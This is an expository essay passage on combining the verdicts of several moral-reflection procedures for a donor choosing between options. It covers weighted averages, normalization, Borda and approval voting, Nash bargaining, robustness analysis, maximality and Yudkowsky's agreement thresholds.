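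A parliament may also have circular preferences even if none of its delegates do. If three equal parties rank three options as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major defect. They add that political theorists have never agreed on the best kind of parliament, so the analogy cannot supply a complete set of rules.

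### Delegates for runs

In an ensemble, each delegate would represent one run. Run 8's delegate would argue for B and run 2's for C. The three scores from each run would not be enough, because bargaining produces new options, such as a gift to B with conditions attached. The designer would also have to ask each reflecting donor to score those options.

The meaning of a delegate's weight is less clear. Kira gives the first view 40 seats because she thinks it is 40% likely to be true. If there is an independent moral truth, the donor can likewise give more seats to the runs whose results are more likely to be true. An idealizing subjectivist can't, because on that view there is no independent truth for the results to match.

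The weights could express how much the donor trusts each procedure today. If she would rather defer to solitary reflection than to a group, the four solitary runs get more weight. But her trust may change with her mood or what she has been reading, as Carlsmith noted of attitudes to methods in general.

Fairness is another possible basis. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) treat the credence in a theory as the share of people who support it. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe a parliament whose delegates represent individual members of the public. People have a claim to be heard even when nobody knows who is right. A run seems to have no such claim, since the designer wrongs nobody by leaving out run 6 and can create any number of further runs.

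The calculations below give each run a weight of 1/8. For an idealizing subjectivist, this weighting is a decision about how much influence each procedure should have, and the designer should report it as a decision.

### Weighted averages

The expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

EC(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a)

where p is a run's weight and u(a) is its score for the option. With equal weights, this is the ordinary average: 5 for B, 4.5 for C and 3 for A. B wins.

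This result depends on a point meaning the same in every run. Averaging also lets a single extreme score determine the outcome. If the scale had no lower limit and run 2 had scored B at −100, B's average would be −7.5, even with the other seven donors' scores unchanged. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human, which could dominate the decisions of someone who gives it almost no credence.

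One remedy is to normalize the runs, or put them on a common scale. The simplest way is to give the worst option in each run 0 and the best option 1:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

C now wins narrowly. B's 5.5-point lead in run 8 shrinks to 0.79, while C's 4.5-point lead in run 2 becomes 1.

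Another way to normalize is to equalize the variance of each view's scores, an approach supported by work that Newberry and Ord cite. For the donor, this also gives C a narrow win. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes that every view should distribute the same total among the options. If each run distributes 100 points in proportion to its scores, C averages 38 and B 36. But this result depends on where the scale starts. If the donor had rated the options from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, adding 10 to every score, B would win by less than a point.

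Leicht describes a tension between giving views equal influence and respecting differences in how much is at stake according to each view. The best and worst options are 1.5 points apart in run 1 but 7 points apart in run 8. Scaling both runs to the same range treats a donor who found the choice fairly unimportant like one who found it very important. That is fair if the two donors just used the numbers differently, but it discards information if one of them discovered that the choice matters more.

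Scaling also makes the result depend on option A, which no run favours. Without A, each run gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other option, so B and C tie. One solution is to set the scale using only the Pareto frontier, the options that remain after removing any that every view ranks below the same other option. This excludes A, because all eight runs prefer C to A. The result then no longer depends on A, but the donor is left with a tie between B and C.

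### Voting with rankings

Borda voting uses only the order of the options, so the donor does not need to compare points between runs. An option earns one point for each option ranked below it:

Borda(a) = Σ pᵢ × (number of options that run i ranks below a)

If each run counts once, C gets 12 points, B gets 10 and A gets 2. C does well because it never comes last, while B comes last in runs 2 and 4.

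The result again depends on A. Without it, B and C would get four points each. A designer could tip the vote towards B by adding a slightly worse version of B, ranked directly below it in every run. B would gain eight points and C only four, so B would win 18 to 16.

In approval voting, each delegate approves every option that scores above some threshold. If the threshold is 3.5, C gets eight votes and B gets six. If it is 5, B gets four and C gets none.

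### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a fallback, which is what happens if the delegates can't agree. The best agreement is the one that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the fallback, with weights as exponents:

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

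Here d is the fallback's value in each run, and every delegate must get at least that much. Multiplying all the scores in one run by ten doesn't change which agreement wins, so this method doesn't need a common scale either.

Suppose the donor can split her gift, the value of a split is the weighted average of its parts, and the fallback is A. No money should go to A, because C is better in every run. If a share x goes to B and the rest to C, run 2's delegate gains 1.5 − 4.5x. This gain falls to zero when B gets a third of the money, which makes the whole product zero. The best split is about 8% for B and 92% for C.

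But nobody has to fund A if imaginary delegates fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement, and suggest several possible fallbacks:

| Fallback | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|
| Fund option A | 8% | 92% |
| Each delegate gets their worst option | 40% | 60% |
| Each delegate gets the worse of B and C | 50% | 50% |
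| Follow a run chosen at random | 50% | 50% |

The choice of fallback is therefore another choice point, and a more important one than many of those inside the runs.

The formula favours compromise because it gives extra weight to delegates who would otherwise gain little. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it ranks splitting the gift no higher than a lottery that gives all the money to one option, where each option's chance of winning equals its share of the split. Most people who like to split their donations would not be just as happy with the lottery, so the formula does not seem to justify their preference.

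They also show that the result depends on how a person divides up their decisions. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories. On the utilitarian one, killing is slightly better and reducing extinction risk is much better. On the common-sense one, killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. If she applies the bargaining formula to each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should follow each theory on the decision where its stakes are higher, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. This is worth 9 on both theories, while the two coin tosses are worth 0 on average.

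The donor will make other gifts, so she has the same problem. Bargaining over all of them at once would allow better trades, but nobody can list every future decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one form of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining, partly for this reason.

### Copies of the same run

If a designer adds three exact copies of run 2, there are eleven runs and B's average falls from 5 to 3.6, so C wins. The copies contain no new reasoning, but each gets its own weight in the average. Even one copy would be enough for C to win, because it lowers B's average to 4.44.

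Theories with credences do not have this problem. If Kira splits a view with 30% credence into three identical versions, each gets 10% and the average stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that Nash bargaining is also unaffected by such splits. The designer can get the same protection by dividing the original run's weight among its copies, so that the four versions of run 2 get 1/32 each.

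Near-copies are harder to handle. Runs 1 and 5 have identical scores but use different priors. Counting them as one run would hide the useful fact that solitary reflection under the harms framing leads to the same result with either prior. The designer could instead give each prior half the weight before looking at any results, then divide each half among that prior's variants. Adding more versions of the simple prior would then no longer increase its total influence. Someone would still have to decide whether a new version is a variant of the simple prior or a third prior that deserves its own share.

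### Rethink Priorities' parliament

The research organization Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that applies several of these methods to charitable giving. The tool scores each worldview from 0 to 1 on how much weight it gives to different beneficiaries, such as humans, fish or future people. Other scores cover how much preventing harm matters compared with creating benefits, what makes an outcome good, and how much risk is acceptable. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and values justice rather than pleasure.

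The tool also includes 19 hypothetical projects. Each project's scale is the value it would create if it succeeded and all its effects counted in full. The tool adjusts for the chances of failure, harm and unusual success. If 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to birds and mammals, the 10% counts for nothing under a worldview that ignores animals. The tool combines all these figures into a score for each project under each worldview.

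To model the effective altruism community, the team used a 2019 survey in which about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. They gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews and compared three projects in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three on global catastrophic risks.

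| Method | What it recommended |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects on catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | The widest mix of causes |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as the marketplace |

Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the least popular project and transfers its votes to the voters' next choices until one project has a majority. The moral marketplace divides the budget among the worldviews and allocates each share according to that worldview.

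The delegates and projects were the same throughout, so the method alone produced these differences. Some follow directly from the design, since ranked-choice voting always funds a single project and the marketplace usually funds several. The results are weaker evidence about what this community should fund. The survey asked which moral view people identified with most, not how much they cared about shrimp or future people, so the team had to estimate how many seats each detailed worldview deserved.

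The healthcare version, with six invented participants and five responses to COVID-19, shows a similar pattern. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness put the whole budget into vaccine research, which was strongly favoured under two worldviews. The winner under Borda voting was a campaign to encourage vaccination, which ranked fairly high under every worldview. My Favourite Theory gave no answer because all six worldviews had equal weight, and it would give none for the donor's eight runs for the same reason.

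### The Cassandra Fund

The Cassandra Fund, one of Rethink Priorities' imaginary projects, tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival so that governments will pass safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, but it did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament that represented all worldviews equally.

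The team then multiplied its scale by ten. Expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining now favoured the fund, but approval voting still did not. On some worldviews only people alive today matter, so a larger future makes no difference. This limits how much a change of scale can affect an approval vote. In an average, a huge increase on a few worldviews can outweigh indifference on all the others.

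A tenfold error in such a number would not be surprising, because the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how long humanity would survive without it and how good people's lives would be. The team acknowledges this uncertainty and says it chose default scales that made the worldviews rank the projects in intuitive ways. The fund's poor first result therefore partly reflects what the team found plausible beforehand.

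The test shows that the combination method affects how much its input numbers matter. A designer who used only approval voting might conclude that the scale hardly matters, while one who used only averages might conclude that it matters a great deal. The ensemble should therefore include the method as a choice point and vary it together with the others.

### When the combined result contradicts every view

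The weak Pareto principle requires a method to rank one option above another if every view does. Borda voting and averages with fixed weights satisfy it. Approval voting may not. With a threshold of 5, for example, neither C nor A gets a vote, although every run prefers C to A. Szabo and Modgil prove that averages can also violate the principle if the weights change with the context.

They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with only one fire. It gives 60% credence to act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 40% to two-level utilitarianism, which follows a rule where one applies and calculates consequences otherwise. Both theories favour the left room, act utilitarianism by 1 to 0 and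 two-level utilitarianism by 4 to 3.

The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so it reduces the credence of any evaluation that relies on such predictions to a tenth. For the left room, both theories rely on predictions. Their weights fall equally and return to 60% and 40% when the robot rescales them to add up to 100%. For the right room, the two-level theory relies on a simple rule about saving lives and keeps its full weight, so the weights become 13% and 87%. The totals are:

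Left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

Right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot goes right, although both theories prefer the left room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. For example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted men at a higher overall rate than women, although individual departments admitted women at higher rates. This happened because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

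They regard the violation as acceptable, since unreliable evaluations should count for less. But in this example the reductions cancel out, so the left room isn't penalized for being hard to evaluate. The right room wins because weight moves from a theory on which it scores 0 to one on which it scores 3. If the robot's predictions about the insulin are doubtful, it would make more sense to correct the left room's score than to shift weight between theories when evaluating the right room.

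An ensemble designer might adjust weights in the same way, for example by trusting group reflection about A but not about C. This could reverse a unanimous preference for C over A if some run scored A higher than another run scored C. It could not do so in the donor's case, because A scores 3 and C scores 4.5 in every run. Using the same weights for every option prevents such reversals.

### Choosing a method for choosing methods

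The donor now has several methods that disagree. She could let the methods vote, but the three ways of normalizing that favour C are very similar, so she would have the problem of near-copies again. She would also have to choose between Borda voting, averaging and bargaining to combine the methods, and defend that choice.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli illustrates this regress in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He imagines asking an adviser called Tim what to do when moral rules conflict, and Tim gives him a higher rule. When he doubts that rule too, Tim offers a still higher one. But the two higher rules may conflict, and then Sepielli can't tell which to follow.

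In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply that people can't have infinitely many doubts. Someone may be capable of doubt at any particular level without being in doubt at every level, and human minds can hardly make sense of the fourth level. They sketch a rule under which people go up until they reach a level where they are not uncertain, then follow the theory they find there. Someone who has never considered the question at a given level counts as not uncertain. The rule gives almost everyone an answer, but a person could end up following a theory mainly because they stopped thinking before they found a reason to doubt it.

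Sometimes the disagreement shrinks at each level. Suppose the donor is torn between giving B 8% and 50%. The ordinary average is 29%, and the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 20%. If she doesn't know which kind of average to use, she can apply both again to 29% and 20%, which gives 24.5% and 24.1%. One more step makes the difference negligible. However, a different pair of averages might give another figure, and the approach doesn't help if the donor has to give everything to one option.

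In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney accepts that at least one norm must apply to everyone, whether or not they believe it. He argues that only one is needed, the enkratic principle, which says roughly that people should do what they believe they ought to do. *Moral Uncertainty* similarly concedes that even the advice to handle uncertainty however you see fit is a rule that applies to people who reject it.

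These replies explain how the donor can stop but don't make one method better than the others. If she is convinced that a point means the same in every run, she can take the average and fund B. If she trusts only the rankings, she can use Borda voting and fund C. If she has no settled view about either, the enkratic principle gives her nothing to act on.

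## Acting only on conclusions that survive across procedures

The donor could leave some disagreements unsettled and act only on robust conclusions, meaning those that hold in all or nearly all admissible runs. The clearest one in her eight runs is that C is better than A. How much she should trust it depends on why the runs agree.

### Is agreement evidence?

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) made an influential case for trusting results that several models share. Levins estimated that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, and then can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or the simplification. Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He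 wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result is more trustworthy when these models agree on it.

For example, three of his models implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. The first allowed only separate types of environment, the second allowed a continuous range, and the third added simple genetics.

Levins also described two models whose agreement is misleading. Both imply that a population with a higher natural growth rate will be smaller on average. But both also unintentionally make a population with a high growth rate shrink faster whenever it exceeds what the environment can support. In the simpler model, adding deaths from an outside predator can reverse the result.

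Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a false assumption.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, argues that robust results are conditional statements. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey become relatively more common. This still happens in models that limit the number of prey or how much each predator can catch, although other features of the simplest model disappear. Biologists can conclude that the pesticide favours prey if predator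 numbers depend mostly on prey growth and prey numbers depend mostly on predator deaths. They then have to check whether a real ecosystem meets that condition. On Weisberg's account, comparing models only identifies such statements, and the reason to believe them is that this kind of mathematics has described real populations well before.

The donor can check whether her own result depends on a similar condition. Suppose every run assumed that she could later spend the reserve on anything, including A, without losing any money. The runs would then show only that C is better than A if this assumption is true, which she can check by reading the terms of the reserve.

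Climate scientists face the same problem. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what follows when the models of the time agree on an interesting hypothesis about the future. None of the arguments she considered showed that the hypothesis was likely to be true, or even that scientists should be significantly more confident in it.

Most philosophers blame the models' lack of independence. Dethier replies in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that even very similar models can provide some evidence. For example, suppose there is an independent moral truth, and each of the donor's eight runs is twice as likely to rank C above A when C is better as when it is not. Their agreement would favour C by 256 to 1 (2⁸) if the runs were independent, and by only 2 to 1 if they were exact copies, which is still evidence.

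Agreement can also count against a conclusion. Suppose three runs each have an independent 60% chance of favouring C if C is better. If C is not better, there is a 30% chance that a shared mistake makes all three favour it, and otherwise none of them does. A single run favouring C is evidence for C. But the chance that all three favour C is 21.6% if C is better and 30% if it isn't, so complete agreement is evidence against C. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that agreement can raise confidence somewhat without independence, but high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

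Dethier thinks the larger problem is the kind of question climate scientists now ask. Suppose every model predicts that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2°C and 4.5°C. Their agreement supports the range from 1.5°C to 4.5°C over values outside it. But all the predictions also fall between 2°C and 5°C, so the agreement doesn't help scientists choose between these two ranges. Similarly, if every run recommended that the donor fund vaccine research, that result would fit both a principle of funding science and one of funding health. She would know what to do with this gift but not which principle should guide the next one.

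### When agreement helps make something valuable

For an idealizing subjectivist, the donor's idealized preferences determine what is better for her, and the runs do not measure a separate truth. If the eight procedures idealize her equally well, C is better than A for her because she would prefer it after any of them. If all eight reflecting donors value keeping their options open, that is part of what makes C better rather than a shared error. A shared factual mistake, such as the wrong terms for the reserve, would still undermine the result.

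The two views differ most when a new run disagrees. If runs are evidence, one run that disagrees slightly weakens the case for C. If runs determine what is valuable, one admissible run that disagrees makes it indeterminate whether C is better than A. Subjectivists therefore have a reason to insist on unanimity that believers in an independent moral truth lack.

Agreement between people, such as Yudkowsky's coherence, can also matter for fairness, since a policy that everyone would accept after reflection may be fairer than one that some would reject. Runs of a procedure have no claim to fairness, so a threshold that is fair to people may not be right for runs.

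### Rules for partial agreement

Under a unanimity rule, the donor accepts only conclusions that hold in every run. No option comes first in all eight runs, so she can't conclude which is best, but she can conclude that C is better than A.

Under maximality, she rejects an option only if a single other option beats it in every run. She therefore rejects A and keeps B and C. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) names the statistician Peter Walley as the rule's champion and traces the idea back to work by Robert Aumann in 1962.

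*Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) describes a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which keeps an option only if it is best in at least one run. Williams's Caprice rule works the same way. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), maximality keeps every option that E-admissibility keeps, and sometimes more. An equal split between B and C, valued at the average of their scores, is not best in any run, so E-admissibility and the Caprice rule reject it. Maximality keeps it because neither B nor C beats it in every run. A donor who wants to be free to compromise therefore has a reason to prefer maximality.

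She could also accept conclusions that hold in a large share of the runs, such as 85%. If the threshold is too low, she may reject every option. If three equal groups of runs ranked the options like the three parties whose votes went in a circle, each option would lose to another in two thirds of the runs. Any threshold above two thirds prevents this with three options, but with ten options the threshold has to be above 90%.

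Even a high threshold can accept a set of conclusions that never all hold in the same run. Suppose ten conclusions each hold in nine out of ten runs, but each fails in a different run. A 90% threshold accepts them all, although no run supports all ten.

Maximin selects the option with the highest worst-case score. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this to playing against an opponent who chooses the worst conditions for you. Minimax regret selects the option that minimizes the donor's largest possible loss from following the wrong run.

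| Option | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Maximin chooses C, and minimax regret chooses B. If the donor can split her gift, minimax regret gives about 55% to B and 45% to C, which reduces the worst regret to about 2.5 points. Maximin still gives everything to C.

Both rules assume that a point means the same in every run, and a few extreme scores can determine the result. If run 8 had given B a score of 8 instead of 10, C's worst regret would fall from 5.5 to 3.5, and minimax regret would choose C. Adding an option can also change the choice, even if the new option isn't chosen. With the original scores, if a new option D scores 9 in run 2 and 0 in every other run, B's worst regret rises to 9 while C's stays at 5.5. Minimax regret then chooses C, although D has a worst regret of 10.

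### One dissenting run

Suppose the designer adds a ninth run, which scores A at 6, B at 5 and C at 4.5.

| Rule | Eight runs | Nine runs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Rejects A | Rejects nothing |
| 85% threshold | Rejects A | Rejects A |
| Maximin | Chooses C | Chooses C |
| Minimax regret | Chooses B | Chooses B |
| Average | Chooses B | Chooses B |

A's average rises from 3 to 3.3, and the other averages don't change. But no option now beats A in every run, so a single procedure has overturned the only conclusion that followed from maximality.

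This problem gets worse as the ensemble grows. If each procedure has an independent 2% chance of giving an eccentric answer, a conclusion that every procedure would otherwise support has an 85% chance of surviving eight procedures, a 13% chance of surviving 100, and almost no chance of surviving 1,000. A designer who requires unanimity would therefore have fewer conclusions to act on the more procedures they ran.

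A threshold of 85% solves this, since C still beats A in 8 of the 9 runs. But unlike with unanimity, duplicate runs can change the result. If the designer includes three copies of the new run, C beats A in only 8 of 11 runs, or 73%, and A is back under consideration.

Another remedy is to give barely admissible procedures less influence. The essay *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, and that maximality is not the only measure of how well expected outcomes justify an action. There is no sharp line between admissible and inadmissible procedures either. The designer could rank procedures by how much the donor trusts them, then report how far down the list a conclusion holds. Reporting that C beats A in the eight most trusted runs but not in the ninth is more informative than reporting only that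 the runs disagree.

The designer has to settle the ranking, like the list of procedures, before seeing the results. Otherwise, a designer who dislikes a conclusion can call the procedure behind it eccentric. Some flaws justify excluding a procedure whatever it concludes, such as skipping half the arguments or replacing Fred with something unrelated to him. If the ninth run has no such flaw, the donor should treat its disagreement as a finding and try to understand it before letting the other runs outvote it.

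### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, developed robust decision making, a method for long-term planning. Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate how it would perform in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it to reduce those failures, and test it again. Water planners, for example, can use the method to find which combinations of drought and rising demand would leave a region short of water.

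In an ensemble, procedures take the place of futures. Suppose the donor says a plan fails in any run where it scores more than 3 points below the best option. Funding B fails only in run 2, which combines group reflection with the intuitive prior and the harms framing. Funding C fails in runs 6 and 8, which combine group reflection with the simple prior. Both plans fail only when she reflects in a group, so she has a reason to examine the group discussions first. If she finds that people changed their minds because they were tired of arguing, and drops the group runs, neither plan scores more than 1.5 points below the best option in any remaining run.

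She can also revise the plan. If she gives B anything from 46% to 66% of the money and C the rest, the plan doesn't fail in any run. With a stricter limit of 2 points, no split passes, so whether she can find a suitable split depends on how large a loss she will accept. The method doesn't set that limit, but she can use it to see which splits each limit would rule out.

Water planners can also monitor rainfall and switch to a backup plan if a drought begins, but the donor will have no comparable way to find out whether the simple prior was right.

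### Steering and preventing

Yudkowsky's 2004 text has a version of acting on robust conclusions in which preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. The system needs more agreement when people's extrapolated wishes would steer humanity into a narrower range of futures. When those wishes are to avoid a range of futures, a narrower range requires less agreement and lets the system heed warnings from more distant future selves.

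A plan to move everyone into one type of city would close off almost every other future, while a ban on one weapon would leave nearly all of them open, so people would lose little if the ban were a mistake. But many decisions are harder to classify. A gift to future generations could steer them towards a particular way of life or prevent a single catastrophe. Yudkowsky gives no way to measure how narrow a range of futures is.

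The system leaves options open where extrapolations diverge, and stops if they are too chaotic. Arbital adds that it matters how much people disagree. If they agree that they don't want a machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and leave the toppings alone. If they seem to agree on nothing at all, the designers have probably chosen a silly procedure and should rethink it.

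Making prevention easier can protect minorities and those who have no vote. Arbital gives the example of animals. In a world with superintelligence, few people would gain much from hurting them, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it.

But a small group can abuse its power if the others have to bargain with it. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this danger in a moral parliament whose fallback is to put a randomly chosen member in charge. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For the others, the fallback is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. So they would rather give the 1% everything and get nothing, which is worth 0. A right to block one act is less dangerous, as long as its holders can't trade it for something.

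### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Later in the same text, Yudkowsky worried that these rules would make the system too hard to improve, because large changes to the programmers' initial procedure might need "unrealistic unanimity". He saw this problem in requiring compromise, since one reflecting donor out of eight could keep a unanimity rule in place.

He therefore decided that rules about agreement might suit the society the procedure eventually creates, but should not be part of the initial procedure if they get in the way of replacing it. Such rules are guesses, add complexity, and are often harder to remove than to add. Elsewhere he suggests that a system might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, and that this might be enough even for a decision as important as writing the next procedure, with about a fifth of humanity opposed.

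Lower thresholds are dangerous too, because 80% of people might vote to exclude the other 20%, which Yudkowsky called a real possibility. He still refused to write a list of rights into the initial procedure, because he expected at least three out of ten to be wrong. Instead, he would allow the programmers, or a Last Judge, to switch the system off but not to steer it. This veto is hard to exploit because its holder can't choose what happens instead. But it protects the minority only if the holder sees the danger and cares about it.

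A high threshold for agreement protects people from bad changes, such as a majority removing their protections, but it can also block improvements to a bad starting procedure. One compromise is to require less agreement for changes that people can undo, and more for those they can't, such as taking away someone's vote.

### When almost nothing survives

Strict rules may leave the donor with no guidance, a problem that also arises in recent work on uncertain beliefs. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that evidence is sometimes too weak to justify one exact probability, and that we should then represent our beliefs with a set of probability distributions. If we also accept maximality, we prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. An ensemble has the same structure, with runs in place of distributions.

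When actions may have large effects on the distant future, some distributions will usually favour one action and some the other. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. Maximality then rules out hardly any options. The donor can still act, because maximality permits her to fund either B or C, but a rule that required every run to recommend the same option would leave her unable to act.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops the common-sense idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about. In one version, people base their decision on the largest groups of beneficiaries about whom they are not clueless. This would often favour helping people now over trying to improve the distant future.

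The main objection is that bracketing can produce circular rankings. Suppose the donor compares options by their effects on everyone if all her runs agree, and otherwise only by their effects on people alive now. All the runs agree that C is better than A, so C beats A. The runs disagree about A and B, and A helps people alive now more, so A beats B. The runs also disagree about B and C. If B helps people alive now a little and C, the reserve, doesn't, then B beats C, which completes the circle. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of applying bracketing to a series of decisions keeps people from trading in circles until they have lost money.

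Bracketing gives the donor a decision, but it may make her overlook what matters most. If half of her procedures imply that future generations have an overwhelming claim on her, different results from the other half are a weak reason to leave future people out of the comparison.

Arbital suggests a simpler reply, based on ordinary helpfulness. If you can bring only one kind of juice to two people, you look for one they both like. If there isn't one, you pick something one likes and the other doesn't mind, and perhaps toss a coin to decide who gets their favourite. Bringing no juice would not show more respect for their disagreement. Similarly, the donor could use unanimity to rule out A, then choose between B and C by another method, such as the average or her existing commitments. This lets her act, but the difficult choice then depends on the second method, which she still has to defend.

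Yudkowsky also guessed that the more obviously necessary an action is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to agree on it. If he is right, a strict rule would mostly block actions that can wait. Nobody has tested this on a real ensemble, and people have disagreed bitterly about what to do in many past emergencies.

### Defaults and the cost of waiting

A rule that blocks change without strong agreement favours the status quo. Suppose the donor keeps her current plan unless another option beats it in every run. She switches to C if she currently funds A, but keeps her plan if she currently funds B or C. Two donors with identical runs could therefore follow the same rule and end up with different plans, only because they started with different ones.

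A plan to do nothing isn't neutral. If the donor leaves her money in the bank, people she could have helped may die, and chances to reduce a future risk may disappear. As Yudkowsky observes, even "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". A designer should therefore score inaction in every run, like any other option, rather than assume it is safe.

Waiting is most useful when the donor expects to learn something. Suppose she thinks that one of her eight runs is right and that each is equally likely to be. Funding B now has an expected score of 5. If she could find out which run is right before choosing, she would fund B in four cases and C in the other four, for an expected score of 6. A delay certain to give her the answer would therefore be worth up to 1 point, and a delay with only a 30% chance of giving it would be worth up to 0.3 points.

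If there is no fact about which run is right, she has no reason to wait to discover it. But she may still want time to look for mistakes, consult other people affected by her decision, or get used to a choice she will have to live with.

Sometimes she can learn more by acting on a small scale. She could give 10% of the money to B, see what the project achieves, and decide about the rest later. This limits the damage if B was the wrong choice and keeps both B and C available. The result won't settle a disagreement about how to weigh intuitions against simple principles, but it may show that the runs were wrong about what the project can do.

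Small steps can still be hard to reverse. Staff hired with the first grant may lose their jobs if the donor withdraws, and she may become attached to a project she has begun to support. Delay can also be irreversible if the rest of the money would have paid for work that has to happen this year. Before calling either course cautious, she needs to ask what she could still change a year later and what would be lost by changing it.
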